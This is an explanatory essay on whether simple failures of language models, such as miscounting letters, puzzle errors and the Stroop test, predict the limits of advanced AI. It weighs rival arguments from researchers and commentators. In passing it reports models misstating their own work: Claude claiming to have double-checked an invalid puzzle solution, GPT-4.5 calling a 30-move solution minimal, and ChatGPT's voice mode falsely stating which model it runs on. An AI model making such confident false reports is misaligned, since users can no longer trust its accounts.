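# Do Brittle Failures of Language Models Predict the Limits of Advanced AI?

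## What the failures are and what they could predict

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models' abilities are jagged, meaning that a model can do well on one task and badly on another that people find no harder. A brittle failure is the most extreme case, where a model makes an error on a task people find easy despite succeeding at tasks they find much harder. Researchers disagree about whether such failures help predict the limits of later, more advanced systems.

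In July 2026, one model provided examples of both sides of the contrast. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and at the AI company Anthropic, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood in its present form since 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that move every point of space according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how far it stretches or squeezes the space around a given point. The conjecture stated that if this determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, a second polynomial map can undo the first. Alpöge's map has determinant −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so no map can undo it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026),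 using software that checks every step of a proof. Mathematicians quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) mostly called it a milestone, though Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University objected that a counterexample alone is worth far less than a proof would have been, because people learn little from it.

The same month, *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 on 85 questions about pictures. Some questions ask for the order of the labelled points along a tangled rope, and others ask how many separate patches of grassland there are in an aerial photograph. Fable 5 answered 3 of the 85 correctly. Three people, who took about half a minute per question, averaged 96%. When the researchers let the model write and run image-analysis code, it got 43 right.

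These two results are different kinds of evidence. The picture test counts every question, right or wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that announcements of mathematical successes usually leave out the failed attempts, the cost and the amount of help from mathematicians. The Jacobian result therefore shows that the model could contribute to such a discovery, but not how often it would.

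### How the models work

Developers build a language model by next-token training, in which the model learns to predict each token, a small piece of text, only from the tokens before it. At each point in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training raises the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. To write, the finished model computes the probabilities for the next token from the text so far, and the software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

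Language models process text as tokens, which are often several letters long. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) describe this as a compromise. A model that predicted whole words would have to assign probabilities to an enormous vocabulary, including every form of every verb in every language. A model that predicted single letters would need many more predictions, and so more computing power, to produce the same text. The program that splits up the text therefore has a token for each common sequence of letters. The one for OpenAI's GPT-4o splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", so the model receives three code numbers rather than ten letters.

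A model can use facts it learned during training, which are in the weights (also called parameters), or facts the user supplies in the prompt, which are in context. A model may fail to retrieve a name from its weights but have no trouble with the same name when the relevant sentence is in the prompt.

A reasoning model has had further training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps help because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so writing fifty tokens of working first gives it far more computation than answering immediately. The interim results also stay in the text, where later predictions can use them. For the question about "strawberry", the model can spell the word out one letter at a time, which makes each letter a separate token, and then count.

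Many systems can also call tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a program the model has just written. The software around the model is called the harness. In a test, the harness determines what input the model receives, how much earlier text it keeps, which tools it can use and how much it may spend. Fable 5 scored 3 on the picture questions in one harness and 43 in another.

Commercial products have a similar layer, which can mislead people about which model is answering. In September 2026 a user recorded ChatGPT's voice mode insisting that "seventeen" contains three e's, shortly after it had claimed to run on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode runs on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand questions to a stronger model but did not in this case (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*). The recording is therefore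 evidence about the product and GPT-Live-1, not about GPT-6.

### Three standard examples

The reversal curse is a failure of recall in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn from that to answer questions whose answer is A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* and gave its best-known example. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but did not name Tom Cruise when they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

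The standard letter-counting question is how many r's there are in "strawberry". In *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) recalls that it became the internet's stock example of odd AI errors in 2024. The usual explanation for the miscounting is that the model receives tokens and never the letters, but Yank-Jacobs doubts this.

The best-known visual puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet developed in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow.

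### What "predict" can mean

Someone who says these failures predict the limits of AI may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The strongest claim is that the failure is a fundamental limit, meaning that more data, more computing power and targeted training cannot remove it without a new kind of method. Observed errors can hardly establish this, since each comes from a model with a particular size and training. Mathematical arguments can provide stronger evidence, at least for simple tasks. One such task is parity, which is telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) gives a theoretical argument that transformers, the design behind most current language models, cannot compute parity reliably as the strings grow longer.

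But the theorem applies only to a network of fixed size that answers in one go. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) starts with a single-layer transformer trained on a problem equivalent to checking whether the first and last characters of a string match. The same network solves parity, with no further training, if it works in steps: it compares its running result with the next character, writes down the outcome and repeats. So there was an easy way around the limit on answering in one go.

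A more modest claim is that later models will keep making the same error. This can come true without any fundamental limit, if nobody fixes the error. It can also quickly prove wrong. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, while the public tools still miscounted letters in "strawberry", researchers inside the AI companies could see that the next generation of models would count them easily.

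Whether a forecast of continued failure was right depends on what counts as the same error. On 28 April 2026 the ChatGPT account on X announced that the chatbot could finally count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) reports that its journalist then asked GPT-5.5 about "cranberry" and got the answer two, one too few. On this evidence, a forecast that models would keep miscounting the r's in "strawberry" was wrong, but a forecast that they would keep miscounting the r's in some common fruit's name was right. A targeted repair is a change that removes one known failure, and transfer is improvement on tasks the repair did not cover. One journalist's test of one word is weak evidence, but it suggests a repair with little transfer.

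The claim with the most practical weight is that models that fail at these tasks will also fail at consequential work. *Google's AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?* (Divya, 2026) describes an everyday version of it. After Google's AI search summaries got the letters in "Google" wrong in May 2026, people naturally wondered what else in the summaries was inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues make the claim about vision. Radiologists scan images, fingerprint examiners compare prints, and researchers who map the brain trace nerve fibres through microscope images. A model that cannot scan, compare and trace in a controlled picture, they write, "has no path to reliability in these settings".

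Such a prediction is more believable when the tasks are more similar. Fable 5 failed to trace ropes in the same month that it helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, so failure at tracing does not predict failure at all hard tasks. It is much more likely to predict failure at tracing nerve fibres, though Zhang and colleagues did not test medical or microscope images.

Greg Kamradt, president of the foundation that runs the ARC tests, says in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that artificial general intelligence does not exist as long as people can still find problems that humans can do and AI cannot. This is a definition, though it sounds like a prediction. Someone could accept it and still expect AI to solve the last such problem next year.

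### What counts as work that matters

"Consequential work" is also a loose phrase. It can mean valuable work, the tasks people pay for. The test is then whether the output is worth its price after someone has corrected it. An occasional absurd mistake lowers that value without destroying it, if the mistake is easy to spot.

A low success rate may be good enough in research. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open mathematical problems, with the same harness and a budget of $300 per problem for each system. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Each solution still settles an open question, and a proof checker can confirm it. A low success rate can also be enough for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping somebody make a weapon, because an attacker who can try many times needs to succeed only once.

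For reliability, by contrast, a single error counts. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes measuring reliability by the zero-error horizon, the largest size n such that the model answers every problem up to size n correctly. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two factors. A horizon of 20 means that the model gets every product up to 20 × 20 right and at least one product whose larger factor is 21 wrong. Correct answers on larger problems don't raise the score. Brittle failures are directly relevant to work that needs this kind of reliability, and much less relevant to work where people can make many attempts and easily check the results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an overview, lists high reliability over long tasks, learning from few examples and physical work among the areas where people keep a real advantage, but adds that the advantage has been shrinking.

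### How much one failure is worth as evidence

The likelihood ratio states how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Here the observation is a failure, and the rival hypotheses are that it comes from a fundamental limit or that it has a narrow cause, such as the way the software cuts up words. The rule for changing one's mind is a multiplication:

odds after = odds before × P(failure | fundamental limit) / P(failure | narrow cause)

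Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failure of some kind has probability 0.9 if there is a fundamental limit and 0.6 if the cause is narrow. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Someone who began with even odds and then saw the failure would now have odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of a fundamental limit, a probability of 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%. The estimate rises only from 50% to 60% because the failure was likely either way.

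With the same numbers, a success would have moved the estimate further than the failure did. The model succeeds with probability 0.1 under a fundamental limit and 0.4 under a narrow cause, a ratio of one quarter, so a success would lower a 50% estimate of a fundamental limit to 20%. Two people can also reason correctly from the same failure and still be far apart if they start from different estimates. A sceptic about AI who began at 80% for a fundamental limit goes to about 86% after the failure, and an optimist who began at 20% goes to about 27%.

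Repeated failures add less evidence than they seem to. Ten failures with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of nearly 58, but only if they were independent under each hypothesis, so ten miscounted words with a common cause provide little more evidence than one.

Selection weakens the evidence further. People share screenshots of absurd answers rather than correct ones, and with millions of users trying, somebody will find an absurd answer whether or not a fundamental limit exists, so the existence of such a screenshot has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An error rate on questions that the testers fixed in advance is much stronger evidence.

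The remaining dispute is about how probable the failures would be under each hypothesis, and there are three main positions. The first is that simple failures reveal a fundamental limit of the method, which will also show up in serious work. The second is that developers close such gaps once the gaps matter to them, so today's failures are a poor guide to what later models will get wrong. The third is that each failure is evidence about its own narrow cause and very little else.

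## The case that simple failures reveal a fundamental limit

Some researchers think the mismatch between what a language model can and can't do is the most informative thing about it. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala (2025) collects tasks that the leading models of early 2025 got wrong, many of which a schoolchild could manage. He is certain that the models could learn to do each task with some training on it. But he thinks it is a bad sign that all their other training was not enough, because this suggests "some kind of an inability to generalize".

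The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a related argument since 1998. He writes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025) that neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, generalise within the range of examples they learned from but tend to break down outside it.

1. The model fails at a task that is simpler than other tasks it passes.
2. A system that had learned the general rule behind the task would not fail.
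3. So the model has not learned the rule, and its successes elsewhere probably depend on how close those tasks are to its training data.
4. Really new problems are not close to the training data, so the model will fail at them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would have to handle exactly such problems.

On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a particular failure lasts, because training a model on the failed task brings just one more task close to the training data. The next new problem is still as far from that data as before.

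The weak point of this argument is that it infers from one failure how the model succeeds in general. A person can add by following a rule but spell from memory, and a model might likewise have learned a rule for one task and a collection of separate examples for another.

### A failure where the rule is known

Rohit Krishnan's *What can LLMs never do?* (2024) describes an experiment with elementary cellular automata, where the rule the model was supposed to learn is completely known. For most brittle failures, nobody can write down that rule. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a rule that determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form only eight patterns, so a table with eight lines states the whole rule. Under Rule 90, for example, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its left and right neighbours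 differ.

Krishnan gave a GPT model extra training on rows of 32 cells. It learned to predict the next row, even for rules that produce very complicated patterns, but it failed on rows of 64 and 96 cells. The eight-line table works for a row of any length, so the model had not learned the table. He had no success with Conway's Game of Life, which applies a similar rule to a two-dimensional grid, either with the GPT model or with small transformers he built.

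This is good evidence that a model can give correct answers throughout its training range without having learned the rule. Krishnan blames such failures on the way models produce text. He says they work in a single pass and cannot go back to check a result. They also lose track of what to focus on as the steps add up, which he calls goal drift. He concludes that AGI needs "fundamental architectural improvements".

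The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Krishnan's model had to predict the entire row in one run, and the parity example showed that working in steps can change the result a great deal. He mentions a user who got Claude Opus to work through several generations of an elementary automaton. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether a model can play the Game of Life unaided, as long as it can write a program that does. In his view, a model that could recognise when to write such a program would be close to AGI. If he is right, the failure is a limit on the model alone, not on the systems people build with it.

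The article also contains a warning against predicting that models will never solve a problem. Victor Taelin, a software engineer, announced that GPT models would never solve his "A::B" problem, which he presented as proof that they cannot learn anything truly new. He offered $10,000 for a solution, and someone claimed the prize within a day.

### Sotala's sliding puzzle

Sotala's main example is a puzzle on a three-by-three grid with six named pieces and three empty squares. A piece can move one square up, down, left or right into an empty square. The task is to get from a starting position to a target position in the fewest moves.

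| Piece | Start | Target | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | top left | centre | 2 |
| Leaf | top centre | bottom left | 3 |
| Bell | middle left | bottom right | 3 |
| Snake | centre | top left | 2 |
| Star | middle right | top centre | 2 |
| Flower | bottom centre | top right | 3 |

The distances add up to 15, and each move shifts one piece by one square, so any solution needs at least 15 moves. An online solver found one with exactly 15. GPT-4.5 moved the pieces around until they reached the target, then gave its total of 30 moves as the minimum. In the solution from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, pieces disappeared from the board and later reappeared, although its working included the claim that it had double-checked the solution. GPT-4.5 and the three other models he tried all moved a piece diagonally at some point.

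The result changed when Sotala began by asking, in general terms, how to solve such a puzzle. The models then talked about search algorithms, and when he gave Claude the puzzle itself in his next message, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. He describes this as a common pattern, in which a model has learned the right method but doesn't apply it unless prompted. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model never learned anything general, since it had learned a method that works for every puzzle of this kind but didn't use it unprompted.

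It is also unclear how easy the puzzle is in the form a model receives. One commenter tried to solve it under similar conditions, using only written text and no copying and pasting. They repeatedly lost track of the pieces, drew the board wrongly, and confused the current position with the target before reaching a correct 15-move answer, in which they were 80% confident. This is only one person, and they could still see the text laid out on a screen. But their errors look a lot like the models', and nobody would infer from them that the commenter cannot generalise.

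Failures at tic-tac-toe are harder to excuse. Sotala includes a user's account of repeatedly beating OpenAI's o1 with the same strategy in a single chat. When the user encouraged o1 to try something else, it played mirror images of the moves that had just lost. In the last game, it conceded when it was one move away from winning.

### Templates

The examples that Sotala finds particularly interesting come from writing fiction with Claude. In one story, two federal agents with police powers had to investigate a haunted hospital, and Claude suggested that they pose as health and safety inspectors, when they could simply have used their own authority. In another, a character left her jacket in a closet and later touched the object in its pocket. Claude could usually correct such a mistake once he pointed it out. (A commenter objected that real agents do sometimes pose as officers of another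 agency, so even deciding what counts as an error isn't always simple.)

Sotala explains these mistakes with an idea from Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI. In Ruthenis's account, a person builds a detailed model of each particular problem from the bottom up, while a language model works from the top down. It retrieves the closest template from an enormous store, fills in some details and solves the template. Undercover investigators are a familiar template, so Claude used it without checking whether these agents had any reason to hide.

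Ruthenis compares the two methods to colouring in an irregular shape with a pencil and covering it with paper cut-outs. Enough cut-outs of enough different shapes can match the outline as closely as anyone likes, but a complicated outline needs a huge number of them.

He therefore accepts that templates could in principle reach human reliability, but he objects that this would take far too many resources, and he suggests that progress might stall at around the level of GPT-4. That guess looks poor after the Jacobian counterexample. The template account could still be right, because a correct counterexample doesn't show whether the system found it by matching templates or by building a model of the problem. But since the account is compatible with both successes and failures, it is little help in predicting which will come next.

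### Whether a later success can count for nothing

Sotala writes that later models passing all the tasks in his post "will provide zero evidence of their ability to reach AGI", a claim that sounds like special pleading.

As a general rule about evidence this can't be right. Before a test, a person's estimate that there is a fundamental limit has to equal the average of the two estimates they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is:

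P(limit) = P(fail) × P(limit | fail) + P(pass) × P(limit | pass)

If a failure would raise the estimate, a pass must lower it, because the average of the two possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the starting estimate. With the invented numbers from earlier, someone who starts at 50% expects a failure with probability 0.75. Their estimate would rise to 60% after a failure and fall to 20% after a pass, and 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

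Sotala's claim is defensible because the failures have been published. He expects that AI companies may fix them as soon as they read about them. Suppose that after publication a model with a fundamental limit passes with probability 0.9, because its developer has trained it on these tasks, and a model without one passes with probability 0.95. A pass then lowers the estimated probability of a fundamental limit from 50% to about 49%, so it is almost no evidence against one.

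This defence only covers models whose developers could have read the post. Several commenters tried the sliding puzzle on models right away. OpenAI's o1, released months before the post, solved it by writing and running a search program, as did o3. The smaller o4-mini, released within days of the post, gave the answer 15 on its first attempt. Nobody had trained these models on Sotala's puzzle, so their success should be some evidence against his argument, at least for anyone who accepts the use of code.

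Testers can also get around the problem by randomly generating new puzzles of the same kind, but the results can still be ambiguous. Sotala quotes Xie and colleagues (2024), who trained models on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The models memorised heavily and struggled with slight variations, but the training also consistently improved their ability to generalise.

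Marcus defended a position close to Sotala's in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). He granted that newer models got some of his published examples right but maintained that the general problems, such as poor physical and social reasoning, remained. He saw "zero qualitative change" and thought the models still lacked any internal model of how the world works. It is reasonable to care more about the general problem than the example, but there is no agreed test for when a model has solved "physical reasoning", so critics and defenders can always find another example to support their view.

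Sotala does better here because he names things that would change his mind. One is renewed progress in generalisation from making models larger. Another is evidence that reasoning models might alter the overall picture. He was at first 70% confident that they would not, but in the discussion under his post he listed habits that developers could teach them, such as checking a reply against each instruction or asking whether anything in a story contradicts an earlier passage. Habits this general would catch many of the failures he describes, including ones nobody had trained for, so he cut his confidence to 30% at most.

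He also predicted that models would keep improving on tasks with automatically checkable answers "while failing to produce much in the way of novel results". The Jacobian counterexample is a novel result by any ordinary standard. But it comes from mathematics, where software can check the answer, so it does not resolve his doubts about whether models can generalise to fields without such checks.

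### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised in small steps: the Tower of Hanoi, jumping checkers past each other, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks. Adding discs, checkers, people or blocks makes a puzzle longer without changing its rules, so a model that has learned the rule from small puzzles should be able to solve larger ones.

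The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disc to its destination, then the n − 1 discs on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Seven discs take 127 moves and eight take 255.

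Marcus reports that Claude solved the puzzle less than 80% of the time with seven discs and almost never with eight. OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told him that the models performed no better when the researchers gave them the algorithm and asked them only to follow it. Marcus finds this embarrassing because Herbert Simon solved the puzzle with a program in 1957.

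The best-known reply, Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objects that the models may have run out of room to write down their answers, that some of the river puzzles had no solution, and that models did well on tall towers when he asked for a program that prints the moves.

The objection that the models ran out of room holds for the tallest towers. At roughly ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 15 discs would take more than 300,000 tokens, which is more than these models could write. But a list for eight discs needs only about 2,500 tokens, plus whatever the model uses for its working, so a hard limit on length is a poor explanation for a collapse at eight discs.

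Occasional slips don't explain the sudden drop in accuracy either. An eight-disc solution consists of two seven-disc solutions and one extra move, so if the model made errors at a constant rate, a success rate of 80% with seven discs would mean about 64% with eight, not almost zero. Lawsen points to answers that break off with a note that the pattern continues. A model that stops writing out a long list of moves would produce this kind of drop. If that happened here, the test partly measured whether the models would write out a long answer.

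The objection about the river puzzles is correct. The puzzles have no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so marking a model wrong on them doesn't measure its ability. This removes the larger river puzzles from the evidence but doesn't affect the results on the tower puzzles.

A language model can solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program. The program is a few lines long, works for any number of discs and expresses the general rule exactly, so a model that writes it has the rule in some usable form. But as Marcus points out, copies of this program are all over the web, so the model may just be recalling it.

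Marcus also admits that many people fail with eight discs, which further weakens the Apple argument. He answers that AGI ought to combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and that he wouldn't trust important infrastructure to a system without both. This is a sensible demand, but it replaces the original claim, that the models don't have the rule, with the claim that they aren't reliable enough. And if most people find eight discs hard, the models' failure isn't a brittle one.

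These replies weaken Mirzadeh's finding about the supplied algorithm the least, because it doesn't depend on comparing models with people. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist whose work on reasoning models Marcus also cites, interprets such results moderately. He thinks reasoning models learn to approximate running an algorithm over longer and longer stretches, without reliably learning the algorithm itself, but he thinks they can still be useful.

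### The Stroop test

Most people who make this argument say that language models lack something but don't specify what. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) propose that it is executive control, the ability to hold on to a goal and suppress an automatic response that conflicts with it. Psychologists measure this ability with the Stroop test, in which a person might see the word "blue" in red ink and have to name the ink color while suppressing the automatic response of reading the word.

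The researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pictures containing between one and forty words, and released the work as a preprint before publishing it in PNAS Nexus in 2026. With five mismatched words, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly. According to Digital Today's *ChatGPT, Claude stumble in attention test, raising questions for AGI*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 57% with ten words and 15% with forty, while Claude's stayed at about 76% up to twenty words and then dropped to 24%. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, also reports a collapse but gives lower figures for forty words, 1% and 10%.

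As a control, the researchers replaced the words with strings of the letter X, and accuracy was nearly perfect. So the models could see the colours, and the meaning of the words caused the errors. Suketu Patel told Dolan that a transformer's attention can only make the automatic response less likely, whereas executive control would rule it out from the start. He calls the result a sign of a structural constraint.

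One objection is that the models were old. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already available when the study came out, though the team ran further tests that included GPT-5. Patel says that some of the models they studied sometimes write code for the task, and that they tend to get everything right when they do. He doesn't count this as a pass, because a person who blurs their vision to avoid reading the words has also dodged the test. This is a fair point about measuring inhibition, but someone who wants to know what AI systems will be able to do has less reason to exclude code.

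Patel concedes, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," and he expects that more training data would let them handle even longer lists. The Stroop failure is therefore not a fundamental limit in itself. Much like Sotala, he claims that such training would teach the models this one task but not the general ability.

*CogBattery* (2026) gives some evidence on that claim from a text-only version of the test, run on many more models. On mismatched items, the models were right 55.5% of the time and people 92.5%. The models answered with the distracting word on 37.6% of these items, compared with 4.2% for people. Every family of models made this error more often than people did, so the weakness was not limited to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

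But among models with 27 billion parameters or more, the excess shrank from about 33 percentage points to about 9, and only four of the nine showed it. The same nine models made no errors on a task that requires withholding a response to certain signals, where people slipped 21% of the time. It would be odd for larger transformers to close most of the gap if they needed a new mechanism to control automatic responses. But nine models are a small sample, and the text version may be easier than a long list in a picture. de Langis and colleagues (2026) also suspect a deficit in attentional control, because they found that models beat people on working memory but had no matching advantage on other tests of executive function. They think reasoning models don't yet fully make up for this but may in future.

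### What would have to be true

The argument holds only if the failures come from a missing ability rather than an unreliable one, and the two are hard to tell apart in any single model. A commenter on Sotala's post, who had spent months on the question, noted that successive models had improved at both keeping track of a game board and searching through possible moves. Steady improvement of this kind on new puzzles, without special training for them, would suggest that the ability is unreliable, while improvement only on what developers had trained for would suggest a limit.

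The argument also needs a way to measure how far a task is from the training data. As the same commenter complained, nobody has a good one for models trained on a large share of everything people have written. Without one, the reasoning easily becomes circular, because people can judge a task to be close to the training data if the model succeeds and far from it if the model fails.

Another commenter pointed out that psychologists have long found people bad at transferring what they learn. Students who have learned to solve a puzzle often fail to recognise it when the names and setting change. People still do original science, usually slowly and with a lot of checking, so poor transfer on small puzzles cannot by itself rule out general intelligence. Defenders of the argument would have to show that the models' failures are of a worse kind than people's. The tic-tac-toe games suggest that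 they are, but the sliding puzzle doesn't.

Finally, the failure would have to persist when the system can work in steps and run code, since that is how people now use these models. Neither the sliding puzzle nor the Tower of Hanoi meets this condition. The picture questions from July 2026 are somewhat stronger evidence, because Fable 5 still got only about half of them right with code. But those results cover a single generation of models, and they may reflect how models see more than whether they can generalise.

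## The case that developers close such gaps when they choose to

Sotala concedes that training could teach a model every task on his list. Others agree and conclude that such failures mostly reflect where AI companies have put their effort. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who also worked on Tesla's Autopilot, states this view most clearly in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026). He asks how a model that can reorganise a 100,000-line program can also advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, leaving the car at home. He thinks models become good at a task when a computer can check the answers and the company cares about the task. In a post about the talk, Karpathy (2026) says that expected revenue determines which tasks companies care about enough to include in training.

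The argument is that developers often know what causes a brittle failure and how to fix it, but the fix takes work, and they leave the failure alone if almost nobody would pay for the missing ability. When customers will pay for an ability, developers build training data, practice tasks and tools for it, and the models improve quickly. On this view, a failure on a task with no commercial value is weak evidence about what the same methods could achieve if developers tried.

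Programming is the best example of an ability that is profitable to improve. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, and businesses want working code. In April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Karpathy on his blog as saying that the largest share of the team works on such areas for these reasons. Karpathy contrasted this with OpenAI's free voice mode, which he described as slightly orphaned and said fumbles the simplest questions.

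Karpathy also mentions that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, which some people took as a sign of general progress. He attributes much of the improvement to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI decided to add to the training set. If he is right, the improvement was a poor guide to the model's general ability, just as a failure on a neglected task would be. People who dismiss failures for this reason should also discount some of the successes.

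An older version of the view gives developers' choices a smaller role. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that larger models of the same kind would stop making such errors within a year or two, and he bet on it. If increasing model size removes the errors, failures on unprofitable tasks should disappear along with the rest, but under Karpathy's version they should last until developers take an interest in them. The car-wash question fits Karpathy's version better, though he doesn't identify a specific cause for that error and says he is still not fully satisfied with his explanation.

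### Unable or unreliable

The commenter who told Sotala that successive models were getting better at tracking a game board attributed several of the failures he described to unreliability, and thought ordinary computer memory and tools could supply the exact record-keeping that language models lack. The commenter had once collected the strongest challenges they could find to language models' generality, and models improved dramatically on them within four months.

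Sotala answered that his prediction was about important tasks nobody had trained the models for. He added that one could also say optimistic predictions have failed, since people keep hoping that the next model will do more than apply templates and each has disappointed them.

Whether a model is unable or unreliable matters a great deal for reinforcement learning, the kind of training Karpathy has in mind. The model makes several attempts at a task and a program scores them. The training software then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. In a simple form of the method, attempt i out of k gets the weight

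Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

A model with success rate p gets at least one success in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 64 attempts, that is about 47% for a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries, but only about 0.6% for one that succeeds once in ten thousand. Reinforcement learning can therefore make an unreliable ability reliable fairly easily, but it has almost no successes to reinforce if the ability is missing. In that case, developers would first have to supply worked examples, easier versions of the task or partial credit. Asking a model the same question a few hundred times often shows whether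 an ability is unreliable or missing, which a single wrong answer cannot show.

### What the repairs cost

The simplest repair is to add examples of the failed task to the training data, which is very easy when a program can produce the answers. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) reports a significant failure rate for GPT-4o on a test of 7,790 words. An ordinary computer could produce the correct counts for all those words in well under a second. However, this training may fix only the cases it includes, so a model that learns to count the letters in "strawberry" may still miscount those in "cranberry".

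Reinforcement learning costs more, because someone has to build an environment, which consists of a set of tasks, software in which the model can attempt them, and a program that scores the results. Karpathy, in a passage that Willison reproduces, says the environment must let the model start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build such environments, for instance to teach models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. This supports the claim that developers invest in abilities that make money, whereas nobody would build an equally elaborate environment for spelling the names of fruit.

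Longer reasoning needs no new training if the model already writes out its steps, but users pay for the extra tokens and wait longer. Longer reasoning seems to work well for fixing counting errors. *LLM The Genius Paradox* compares reasoning with extra training on the task and with worked examples in the prompt, and finds that reasoning is the most robust and efficient of the three.

A code tool gives exact answers for anything a short program can compute, but the developer has to run the code safely and teach the model when to use it. Adding a rule to the product takes even less work and can be done in minutes. The rule might be a line in the hidden instructions telling the model to spell out a word before counting its letters, or a filter that passes arithmetic to a calculator. It covers only the cases its author thought of, and it has no effect if the software doesn't recognise the case.

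The most expensive repairs change either the tokeniser, which splits up the text, or the training objective, which defines what the model learns to predict. Both are set before the main training run, so changing them usually means repeating much of that run, the most expensive part of building a model. The developer also risks making the model worse at something else.

### Reading bytes or calling a tool

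Letter counting shows how large the difference in computation can be. A model could read text one byte at a time, which in plain English means one letter, space or punctuation mark. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the input would become about four times as long. Individual words can differ widely from that average. According to *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as a single token when a space precedes it, as one usually does in a sentence. With the space, the word is eleven bytes long.

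A fourfold increase in length can raise the cost more than fourfold. Part of a transformer's computation grows in proportion to the length n, and another part, which compares each position with the earlier ones, grows with its square:

cost(n) = a·n + b·n²

cost(4n) = 4·a·n + 16·b·n²

For short texts the first term dominates and the cost roughly quadruples. For very long texts it approaches sixteen times the original.

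Suppose a typical exchange is 1,000 tokens long, the description of a code tool takes 100 tokens, and calling the tool or spelling out a word takes 50. Apart from the fourfold figure, these numbers are illustrative.

| Repair | Extra length, ordinary question | Extra length, question about letters |
|---|---|---|
| Reading bytes | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Code tool | 100 | 150 |
| Spelling out the word | 0 | 50 |

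If one question in 10,000 is about letters, spelling out the word uses an average of 0.005 tokens per question, and reading bytes uses 600,000 times as many. The tool uses about 100 tokens per question, mostly for its description, which a product would already include if it had a code tool for other purposes. Even if every question were about letters, the tool would use a twentieth as many tokens as reading bytes.

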